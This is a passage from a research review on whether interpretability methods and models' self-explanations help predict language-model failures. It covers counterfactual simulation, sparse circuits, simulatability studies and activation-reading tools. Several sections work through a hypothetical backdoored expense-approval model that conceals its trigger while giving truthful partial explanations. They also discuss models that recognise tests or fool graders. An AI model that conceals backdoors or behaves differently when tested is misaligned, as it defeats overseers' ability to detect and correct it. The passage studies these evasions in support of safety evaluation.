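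In the city task, the researchers started the prompt with two example cities from one country, then asked about a city in another. The choice of example country changed how much the alteration hurt accuracy, which was 89% with examples from Vietnam and 72% with examples from Suriname. A standard confidence score was least informative where the model made the most mistakes. Its AUROC fell from 0.903 with the Vietnam examples to 0.693 with the Suriname examples, while the AUROC of counterfactual simulation stayed at about 0.93.

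To separate the effect of location from that of the method, the team also trained the same kind of probe at the last token and at the site of the causal variable. On ordinary prompts, the two did equally well in the price task (0.955) and in the city task (0.895). On altered prompts, the probe at the causal variable did better in all four settings, by 2 to 10 points. Accuracy on ordinary prompts therefore gave no reason to prefer either probe, whereas the interventions identified the one that did better on altered prompts. This counts in favor of intervention tests, at least compared with prediction tests that use only familiar inputs.

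All these scores come from test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On the longer Harry Potter passages, the model failed only about 4% of the time, so a detector with a good AUROC could still produce mostly false alarms there.

### Where a better intervention score stops helping

Huang and colleagues also compared interchange intervention accuracy with the AUROC for predicting correct answers on ordinary prompts across many candidate locations. The two rose together until interchange intervention accuracy approached 1, where the relationship disappeared. Among locations with nearly perfect intervention accuracy, some predicted errors well and others poorly.

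Some of the poor predictors were locations in early layers. The researchers suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not its final answer is right. In the price task, for example, an early layer might represent the item's price. Swapping that price for another would change the answer as the interpretation implies, so the location would pass the intervention test. But if the model always represents the price correctly and sometimes makes mistakes in the later comparison, the location doesn't help predict which answers are wrong.

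On the paper's conference poster, Huang and colleagues write that interchange intervention accuracy "reliably predicts" whether outputs are correct, without this qualification. In the paper, they more usefully conclude that when two locations have similar intervention scores, the one with the higher AUROC is preferable. Researchers can therefore use the intervention test to eliminate bad candidates and the prediction test to choose among the rest. This choice is especially important for rare failures, because a variable that the model computes in the same way in normal and dangerous cases could have a perfect intervention score and be useless as a warning.

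### One model's errors and many models' rules

These results seem to conflict with the bracket experiments, where the presence of sign-matching heads predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though ablating them could make it follow the rule more often. Huang and colleagues write that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behavior, but the bracket heads are a counterexample to this as a general claim. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, an early workshop version of the bracket study, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) had argued that causal intervention is not the only basis for explaining how a model behaves.

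The two studies predict different things, though. Li and colleagues compared hundreds of models and predicted which rule each would follow. A head can help predict this if it appears in the same models as the rule. Training may produce both together even if the head contributes nothing to the rule. Huang and colleagues looked mainly at one model and predicted which of its answers would be wrong. Many features of a single model's activations happen to track correctness on familiar prompts but can stop doing so when the prompt is reworded. Features that the model uses to reach its answer are more likely to stay informative. Correlations across models can weaken too, as the bracket heads' did on unfamiliar training settings.

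Unlike the bracket forecast, counterfactual simulation requires the altered prompt and many additional runs of the model. The researchers didn't apply it to a 70-billion-parameter model because they lacked the computing power. Counterfactual simulation could help flag a dangerous input that has already arrived, but it doesn't identify which inputs testers should try. *Inside-Out*, a study of image models, similarly derives one circuit-based measure for choosing a model before deployment and another for monitoring it afterward.

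### Building an input that should fail

A mechanism is more useful to testers if they can use it to predict where the model will go wrong. One example is the "@@" insertion that disrupts line breaking. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, the researchers first used interventions to confirm how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters. The model stores the count in a six-dimensional part of its activations, and removing this part did substantial damage only where the next token was a line break. In one passage with lines of at most 50 characters, the model was 42 characters into a line and the next word, with its period, needed ten more characters. The researchers could change whether the model broke the line by replacing the stored count with the average activation for other counts.

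These interventions supported the account of the counting mechanism, but the researchers discovered its weakness to "@@" only by watching the heads on other text. They then found that the effect also occurs when the model is explicitly asked to compare the lengths of two pieces of text. When "@@" was inserted into one of them, the model's choice depended on how much text followed the marker, as if the count had restarted there. Knowing the mechanism therefore helps predict both whether the model will make a mistake and in which direction.

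A second case is cleaner, because the failures follow from the mechanism itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, leaving only about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit then connects to few others, which makes it much easier to trace how the network performs a task. One task was to close a list of numbers with "]" if the list is flat and "]]" if it is nested inside another list.

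The circuit for this task has three steps. First, the network marks every opening bracket. Next, an attention head averages these marks over all the tokens so far, which the network uses as the nesting depth. Finally, another head compares the average with a threshold and produces "]]" if it is high enough. The researchers tested the circuits across their tasks. Performance was preserved when they replaced the activity of everything outside a circuit with its average, but was severely damaged when they removed the circuit.

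An average is a poor way to count brackets. As a simplified example, suppose each opening bracket adds 1 and the network writes "]]" when the average per token is above 0.07, and "]" when it is below. After 20 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 1/20, or 0.05, and a nested list with two has an average of 2/20, or 0.10, so the network gets both right. But a stray opening bracket in a comment before the flat list would raise the average to 0.10, and we would expect the network to wrongly write "]]". If the nested list runs to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and we would expect the network to wrongly write "]".

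Both predictions came true. A code comment with unmatched brackets caused the model to close a flat list as if it were nested. Long nested lists caused the complete model, not just the extracted circuit, to write a single bracket, and this failure closely tracked the strength of the signal that represents depth. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary dense models of similar ability, which the researchers had not analyzed. The interpretation predicted which untried inputs would cause errors and what each wrong answer would be, whereas counterfactual simulation estimates only whether an answer is wrong.

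Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and interpreting each circuit took a researcher about a day, on tasks picked for their apparent simplicity. The failures also reflect weaknesses in how the network does a known task. A separate mechanism that responds to a secret trigger might not appear in the circuit, because the researchers find a circuit by deleting whatever the task examples don't require.

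### Interpretations as a source of tests

Lee and colleagues propose building hard test cases from a model's internals, and the sparse network is a small working example. They argue that without such guidance, researchers often discover weaknesses only by chance or intuition. Their example is natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Popular datasets for this task contained cues that let a model guess the answer after reading only one of the two sentences. Researchers devised many corrections to the data and to training, but later work found that models trained on both sentences don't necessarily rely on the one-sentence cues. A tester who looks only at the data may therefore test for a shortcut the model doesn't use, and an account of the model's internals could show which shortcuts are worth testing.

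An interpretation has to be specific to predict errors on changed inputs. Saying that a translation model has "entangled" its features for profession and gender is too vague. Lee and colleagues want researchers to commit to a measurable quantity, such as the angle between the parts of the activations that represent the two concepts, because different quantities predict different failures. Even then, researchers may not be able to tell which change in the geometry caused a failure, because two different changes can be consistent with it.

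They rate four families of current methods on whether the resulting claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and none meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders and probes get a "maybe" for prediction. Attention patterns fail all three, which seems too harsh on prediction given how well the bracket heads did. The proposal rests mostly on hypothetical examples, so the failures that Gao and colleagues predicted from their circuit are better evidence that it can work.

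*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, planned for the second half of 2026, that scores predictions of a related but more limited kind. Each entry receives an olympiad mathematics problem, a model that solves it correctly, and a type of alteration, such as changing the numbers. It has to predict whether the model will still succeed on altered versions of the problem. The organizers generate these versions from symbolic templates and score entries by the share of correct yes-or-no predictions.

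This test measures prediction, but the organizers choose the alterations, so it doesn't reward entrants for finding a new kind of failure. Entrants may use any black-box statistic as well as the model's internals, so they don't need an interpretation, and a high score wouldn't by itself show that understanding a mechanism had helped. In preliminary tests on one model, a probe on internal representations reached about 58% accuracy and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty reached about 69%, where guessing would give 50%. The margins of error were large (7.5 and 10 points), but the simpler uncertainty signal scored higher, as entropy often did in the arithmetic study by de Varda and colleagues.

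### What an unknown behavior does not supply

Counterfactual simulation requires a task with a right answer, a description of how the model solves it, and examples on which the model has been shown to solve it that way. The description can be partial. For the exam questions, Huang and colleagues relied only on how the model selects an option from a list, without knowing how it does algebra or law. But the benefit was smaller on these questions. Counterfactual simulation beat the confidence score by only four points when the researchers added the distracting option, and it was not the best method when they relabeled the options.

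The Harry Potter task comes closest to a safety problem, because the model is told to withhold something and sometimes fails. But the researchers already knew exactly what counted as a failure and had located the variable that controls refusal. When they reworded the prompt, the AUROC was 0.772, higher than the baselines but far below the near-perfect scores on names.

Someone looking for an unknown harmful behavior has no such starting point. The behavior may not even count as a mistake under these methods. For example, a model that inserts a security flaw into a program under rare conditions may otherwise write the program correctly, using its usual mechanisms, in which case checking those mechanisms would reveal nothing wrong.

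Counterfactual simulation needs no examples of failure, so it might still detect a trigger that diverts the model from its usual way of doing a task. Huang and colleagues didn't test this use, which would be limited to tasks with already confirmed mechanisms. They suggest that automated tools could eventually propose the mechanism descriptions that researchers now supply by hand, extending the method to more tasks. Linear probes for planted behavior don't require such a description, but they need another way to identify the internal signal that distinguishes harmful cases from harmless ones.

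## Do a model's explanations of itself help others predict its answers?

Language models can explain their answers in words, which spares researchers the work of tracing a mechanism. These explanations rarely name an internal component, so researchers usually have nothing to alter in an intervention test. They can still use the prediction test, in which a person or another model uses the explanation to predict the model's answers to other questions. In studies from 2026, explanations usually helped, though they helped people much less than they helped other models. But the results depend heavily on which other questions the researchers choose, which is a serious problem when the behavior of interest is rare.

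### From forward simulation to a two-phase test

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two ways of measuring simulatability with people. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the model's output and says what must change in the input to get a different output.

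Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made the second task easier to run at scale. They showed people an altered input and asked what the model would do with it, instead of asking them to think of a change themselves. Researchers now usually mean this version by "counterfactual simulation".

Hase and Bansal also measured how well people predict without any explanation, which earlier studies had not done. They tested five explanation methods on small neural networks that classified film reviews or predicted people's incomes from census records. Half the test items were ones the model got wrong, so people couldn't do well just by working out the correct answer to each item. Across more than 2,100 responses from students, the explanations had few clear benefits. LIME, which approximates the model around a single input with a weighted sum, raised accuracy on the census records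 by about 11 percentage points. Explanations that pointed to a similar known case raised accuracy on altered inputs by almost 10 points. The students' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied counterfactual simulation to language models' explanations of their own answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, people will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. *Precision*, the share of such expectations that match the model's actual answers, was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no factual questions. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries don't commonly eat pork, but then answered that it isn't hard to find pork belly there.

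When Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so precision can be used to distinguish bad explanations from better ones. People's judgments of an explanation's plausibility were almost uncorrelated with its precision (0.01). However, a precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because an observer might have guessed many of the answers without it.

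The 2026 studies deal with this by having the observer predict twice:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The observer sees the question, the answer and an altered question, and predicts the model's answer to the altered question.
3. The observer predicts again, this time with the explanation.
4. The researchers put the altered question to the model and score both predictions.

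The difference between the two scores is the uplift.

### Frontier models in seven domains

The largest of these studies, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The questions came from seven datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. A typical question describes a patient and asks whether they have heart disease. The altered question describes another case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain, except for the moral dilemmas, which needed a different procedure. The study used 7,000 pairs of questions, with five models as observers.

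An observer that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most ten points, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Observers predicted GPT-5.2's answers correctly 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. This is a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or a normalized gain of 35%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

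Explanations help partly because they make observers less likely to predict changes that don't happen. When the model's answer stayed the same, observers without explanations predicted a change in 17–39% of cases, depending on the observer. With explanations, they did so in 12–20%. The two strongest observers gained about 5 points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whichever model wrote it, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more in all five families. The advantage was largest for the GPT-5 models, whose normalized gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with substitutes. It was smallest for the Gemma 3 models, at 35.0% and 33.2%. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some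 privileged knowledge of how they decide. Access to a hidden reasoning transcript can't fully explain the advantage, because the Gemma models don't produce one.

In the same figures, explanations from a different model provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. That portion may still be informative, since models trained on similar data may well weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways. But only the remaining tenth reflects anything specific to the model being explained, and a hidden dangerous behavior would typically be specific to one model.

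The gains also varied widely around these averages. The normalized gain was 43% on the diabetes questions but only 6% on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from one Gemma model made predictions worse (−30%). In 6% to 15% of pairs, depending on the model, all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although the count includes pairs that the observers would have got wrong without the explanation.

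In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The explanation was false or at least incomplete, and the test revealed this because the researchers varied the sexes.

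### Small gains for people

Explanations may help people predict a model's answers much less than they help other models do so. In January, Hong and Roth (2026, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*) ran the two-phase test on yes-or-no factual questions, with both people and models as observers. Twenty-eight people predicted GPT-4's answers. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions in 700. Their average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. This is bad for oversight, because an overseer who feels sure has less reason to keep testing.

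The participants' notes show how an explanation can mislead. In one case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs. A participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

Two language models acting as judges gained far more than the human participants, about 30 points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger. These gains may not be comparable to the human ones, because the participants had to guess every time, whereas the judges could apparently decline (the study reports how often they guessed). On one type of question, the weaker judge's accuracy without explanations was only 40.5%, worse than a coin toss. Explanations may therefore have raised the judges' scores partly by making them more willing to answer. The judges were also poor substitutes for human observers, since their predictions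 matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered.

Hong and Roth altered the questions in seven ways. Three language models each wrote a set of new questions, and the other four sets came from specific edits, such as replacing a key word or changing "all" to "some". People's gain from the explanations ranged from −2 points on questions written by GPT-3.5 to +6 on questions with added context. The weaker judge usually gained most when a key word had changed. For the stronger judge, changes to words like "all" and "some" were among the edits with the largest and steadiest gains. The same explanations can look useful or nearly useless depending on how the questions were altered.

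The form of the explanation matters too. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared models' own explanations with feature attributions, which identify the parts of an input that most affect the output. It used 1,204 pairs of questions, with each pair about a single Wikipedia passage. GPT-5-mini predicted the answers of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The gains below are percentage-point increases in the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer, and the ranges cover the three models.

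| Explanation given to the observer | Gain |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | 18 to 24 |
| The sentence that most affected the answer | 10 to 17 |
| A justification the model wrote after its answer | 3 to 4 |
| The words that most affected the answer | −1 to 1 |

Step-by-step reasoning had a clear advantage here, but not in the January study. Mayne and colleagues found that short explanations from the Qwen models helped observers more than the models' much longer reasoning did.

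In the June study, reasoning also helped by revealing facts about the passage. One follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, so the observer correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. A careful reader of the passage could have reached the same conclusion without knowing anything about the model. Hong and Roth found that Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models, by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself.

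### Observers that solve the task themselves

A model acting as an observer may not need the explanation to predict the answer. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues raised this objection in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026). They studied forward simulation of text classifiers, in which an observer predicts the classifier's label. If the classifier infers a person's occupation from a short biography, for example, the observer can read the biography and choose an occupation itself.

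Their main evidence is that an observer given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behavior, scored above 70% on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%. To reach 70%, it must also match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). The same texts apparently mislead both observers and classifiers, so an observer can predict some of the classifier's errors without learning anything about the classifier.

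The content of the explanations often made little difference. For example, two methods both scored 71.2% on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, though one associated dentists with words like "dentistry" and "teeth" and another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against the dentist label.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" prevents the observer from picking the obvious answer, but an explanation can then help simply by revealing which real class each label stands for. Poché and colleagues wrote dummy explanations that revealed only this and nothing about how the classifier works. These beat every real explanation method of the same type.

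The objection has limits. The observers had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, and most still gained a little from explanations. The gains were clearest on a hard task, telling apart similar emotions such as anger and annoyance. Bypassing also distorts a two-phase study less than a single accuracy figure, because subtracting the unaided score removes the accuracy the observer could reach without the explanation. On Mayne and colleagues' questions, which were also hard, the answers that models gave with medium or high confidence were correct only 57–58% of the time, so an observer that only worked out the right diagnosis would often have mispredicted the model.

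Subtraction can still mislead in two ways. If the observer ignores a good explanation, there will be no gain, and the explanation will look worthless. If the explanation helps the observer with the task itself, there will be a gain even if the explanation reveals nothing about the model, as may have happened with the Office of Eastern Medicine.

A better control would combine two steps. First, researchers would have the observer answer the altered questions itself and keep only those where its answer differs from the explained model's, so that solving the task can't help it predict the model. Then they would compare the model's own explanation with one from another model that gave the same original answer. If the observer is learning about this particular model, the model's own explanation should help more. This comparison is necessary because the observer starts out wrong on every selected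 question, so even a confusing explanation that changed its answers at random would look useful. Mayne and colleagues carried out the second step, and Poché and colleagues recommend something close to the first, testing more heavily on the model's errors.

### A trigger that no question contains

Even a perfect control would not make the test sensitive to a rare trigger. Suppose a company uses a model to approve or reject expense claims. The model rejects claims above $500 that have no receipt, but a backdoor makes it approve anything from a vendor called Halden Marine. Someone submits a $620 hotel bill without a receipt. The model rejects it and explains that it rejects claims above $500 without receipts.

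This explanation is truthful, because the rule did produce the rejection. The backdoor played no part, since the vendor was a hotel. Suppose researchers write 1,000 altered versions of the claim, changing the amount or adding a receipt, and observers correctly predict 70% of the decisions without the explanation and 95% with it. The normalized gain is 25/30, or 83%, far above any gain that Mayne and colleagues measured.

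The score would be the same if the model had no backdoor. Adding one Halden Marine claim to the set would lower it by about a third of a percentage point. But suppose the researchers had written 1,000 claims that keep the $620 amount and the missing receipt and change only the vendor, to Halden Marine. The model would approve them all. An observer without the explanation might predict approval 30% of the time, because observers often expect changes that don't happen. An observer with the explanation would predict rejection every time and always be wrong.

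| What the altered claims change | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount or receipt | 70% | 95% | 83% |
| Vendor, to Halden Marine | 30% | 0% | −43% |

Both rows use the same model and explanation. The score covers different parts of the model's behavior depending on which altered questions are used, so the same explanation can look excellent or harmful.

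The usual ways of writing altered questions would tend to miss this vendor. Chen and colleagues had language models generate questions from the explanation, so the questions would be about amounts and receipts. They also dropped questions that the explanation didn't settle, which removed over 40% of those generated for the factual questions. That is reasonable for measuring whether an explanation is accurate about the cases it covers, but it excludes cases the explanation doesn't cover. Mayne and colleagues drew most of their altered questions from real records close to the original. This keeps the questions realistic, but a trigger can appear only if it is already in the data and within two changes of an ordinary case. Using less similar questions wouldn't clearly help either, because in their tests on one model the gain from explanations shrank as similarity fell.

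Hase and Bansal were more willing to use strange inputs. Many of their altered film reviews used wording that no real reviewer would choose. They kept these reviews because a model still responds to such inputs, and they wanted to assess all its possible behavior. This approach is better suited to searching for triggers, although random changes are still unlikely to produce the name of one particular vendor.

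The original form of counterfactual simulation comes closer to what a safety tester needs. Doshi-Velez and Kim would have asked the observer what change would make the model approve the $620 claim. An observer who answered "make the vendor Halden Marine" would have found the backdoor. The truthful explanation would lead the observer to answer "add a receipt", which is correct but doesn't reveal the backdoor. The later version is easier to run because researchers supply the change themselves, but finding that change is the hard part when the trigger is hidden.

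### If the explanation is insincere

Now suppose the expense model could report its backdoor but deliberately conceals it. It can still give the same truthful explanation of the hotel bill and receive the same 83%. The score therefore doesn't show whether a model is concealing a backdoor, has one it can't report, or has none.

The test does penalize a model that lies about behavior the altered questions cover. If the expense model claimed to reject all hotel bills, observers would mispredict its decisions on other hotel bills and its score would fall. GPT-5.2's supposed principle about swerving failed in this way. A deceptive model therefore scores best by describing its ordinary behavior accurately and leaving out the exception.

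A model that recognizes the test could also follow its stated rule only until the test is over. Mayne and colleagues rarely saw signs that models knew they were being evaluated. Their measure is an average over cases, which they say may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. They also leave open how their results apply to models that try to mislead. Further training might make models describe themselves more accurately, but the test questions would still omit the vendor.

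Explanations could be more useful once someone has a suspicious case. Suppose an auditor found that a model had approved a $620 Halden Marine claim with no receipt. An honest explanation might name the vendor as the reason, while a dishonest one would have to give another, perhaps that the expense was urgent. The auditor could then submit urgent claims from other vendors, and the model would reject them, showing that the explanation was false. But the auditor must first find a suspicious claim, and a high simulatability score on ordinary claims doesn't help with that.

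## Do tools that read activations help predict odd behavior in ordinary use?

Tools that read activations might reveal things that a model's explanation of itself leaves out, such as which part of a prompt led to a strange answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested three such tools on odd behavior that language models show in ordinary conversations. Nobody had planted the behavior or knew its cause in advance. None of the tools helped another model predict which changes to the prompt would alter the behavior.

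### Finding odd behavior and its cause

The researchers built an automated pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It has four steps:

1. Run the model under study on thousands of prompts and collect 30 responses to each. About 91% of the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. The rest involved system prompts or software tools.
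2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flag unexpected behavior. It also writes a yes-or-no question for checking whether a single response shows the behavior.
3. Have Opus run 5 to 15 experiments on each flagged behavior. Each experiment edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behavior now occurs.
4. Have Opus, acting as a separate judge, score how well the experiments support the resulting explanation, and discard the investigations that score too low.

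In one case, the prompt asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain a 50-line animation script. The script's randomNum function takes two parameters named "max" and "min". Despite these names, the function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) can return any whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma answered 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When Opus renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which doesn't affect what the code does, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

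Further edits supported the idea that Gemma relied on the parameters' names instead of the arithmetic. It made the mistake 57% of the time when the parameters were named "upper" and "lower", and 20% of the time when they were named "range" and "offset". Removing the rest of the script left the error rate at 93%, so the surrounding code wasn't responsible. Adding a comment that explained what the two parameters do lowered the rate only to 73%.

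An investigation like this costs about $2. Karvonen and colleagues score predictions against the measured results of the experiments rather than the written explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turn each experiment they use into a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they drop experiments that fall in between. Renaming the parameters changed the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The false claims are plausible too, since each describes an edit that Opus chose to test.

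### What the three tools report

A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation down into features from a large learned dictionary:

activation ≈ (strength of feature 1 × direction of feature 1) + (strength of feature 2 × direction of feature 2) + …

Only a few features are active at any one token. Each feature has a short label, which a language model typically writes after looking at text that strongly activates it. In this study, the tool returned the labels of the 15 strongest features at each token the user selected.

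An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, an earlier paper with the same lead author, made oracles by further training copies of the model under study. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add one of the activations they want to ask about, rescaled to match the size of the activation already there:

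new activation = existing activation + (length of existing activation) × (added activation / its length)

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a text is positive or which words came just before it. It can then answer questions unlike those in its training, and it recovered some of the secrets that researchers had trained into models. But it often guesses wrong, and it was not trained to express uncertainty.

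A *natural language autoencoder* doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

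variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

The autoencoders' reconstructions score 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was given a couplet to continue whose first line ends with "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and Opus ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers then edited the description to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to compute the corresponding change in the activation, and applied that change to Opus. This changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so the description had captured something the model uses, at least in this case.

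However, the training doesn't reward true statements. In describing a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than specific details, and that a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several nearby tokens.

### No improvement over reading the transcript

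The test was a form of simulatability. A predictor model read a transcript and a claim about an edit, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also query one of the three tools up to five times. The table shows each predictor's AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
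| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, including when that model reasoned in writing before answering. When the researchers varied how many queries Opus could make and how many tokens it could examine, the tools' effects on its AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, none distinguishable from zero. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing each tool's prompts and settings did not help.

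The natural language autoencoder mostly made Opus more inclined to predict that an edit would have no effect. From the transcript alone, Opus was correct on 73% of the edits that mattered and 74% of those that didn't. With the autoencoder, it was correct on 63% and 81%, and its overall accuracy fell by roughly two points.

### Why the tools didn't help

The tools changed between 8% and 16% of Opus's answers, so the predictors didn't ignore them. But the improvements and the new mistakes roughly canceled out.

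Each claim links a feature of the prompt to a behavior. The tools' outputs almost always described both, but both were usually already visible in the transcript. The predictor needed to determine whether the feature caused the behavior. Karvonen and colleagues had a model search the natural language autoencoder's descriptions for explicit statements that it did. Among 479 claims whose edit changed the behavior, the model found such a statement for only three (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token in the transcripts raised the figure only to 1.2%, so the predictor's choice of tokens doesn't explain the low rate.

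Vaguer hints of a causal link were more common, appearing for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Used alone, they predicted which claims were true with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for reading the transcript. Adding them to the transcript-based predictions improved the AUROC by only 0.001, so nearly everything useful in the hints was already in the transcript.

When the descriptions didn't state a cause, Opus sometimes drew conclusions from what they left out. In an earlier run of the experiment, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must respond in natural language. The descriptions gave no sign that Gemma was distinguishing models that can generate text from those that can't. Opus lowered its probability that the edit would matter from 0.50 to 0.25, and the edit turned out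 not to matter.

Similar reasoning failed in another case. Gemma had to write a script introduction for a tabloid headline about a television star who gave "the crew" more than expected, and it invented a story about secret charity work. The description of the activation at "Crew" didn't mention charity, so Opus thought it less likely that changing "Crew" to "Fans" would matter, lowering its probability from 0.34 to 0.20. But the change made the charity story disappear.

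The descriptions can also suggest the wrong cause. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting for an unrelated tool in the prompt. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers. After reading them, Opus went from leaning slightly toward the right answer, at 0.56, to leaning against it, at 0.32.

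The same kinds of tools have done better on models with planted behaviors. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because narrow training leaves traces in the activations that have no source in the prompt. An investigator can look for a concept that seems out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. When a behavior arises naturally, its cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, which is hard to pick out from the rest.

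### How far the negative result extends

Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that read activations. They excluded methods that alter activations because using one would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to forecast. Their result is therefore not evidence against methods that do alter activations, such as counterfactual simulation, which Huang and colleagues used to predict errors. It is also unclear how well any tool could have done, since the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

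The study also doesn't show why the causal links are missing from the outputs. The activations may contain them in a form that current tools don't extract, and better training could then help. Or finding them may require examining the model's weights or circuits.

In a post about the paper, Karvonen and colleagues give two more reasons for caution. First, anyone who can run the model can find the right answer by editing the prompt, but people most need interpretability when no such check exists. Second, most of the behaviors are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story, and more sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, might be represented more clearly in the activations. Still, they add that failing on simple, checkable behaviors is not an encouraging sign for harder ones.

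Samuel Marks, one of the paper's authors, called the test fair in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the post. The results lowered his opinion of the tools, because some of the causes were hard to see from the transcript and a tool might have exposed them. For example, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. In its written reasoning, it attributed the choice to the show's popularity, but the show was also first in the list. When Opus moved it to the end, the model chose it in 4 of 30 responses.

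Marks is more hopeful about using these tools in cases that are hard to settle by testing inputs and outputs. For example, a model might refrain from harming someone because it suspects it is being tested, without saying so. Researchers could check this by making the scenario more realistic, but it is hard to build a convincing scenario in which a model has the opportunity to kill someone. Another example is a dishonest answer whose flaws are too subtle for people to notice.

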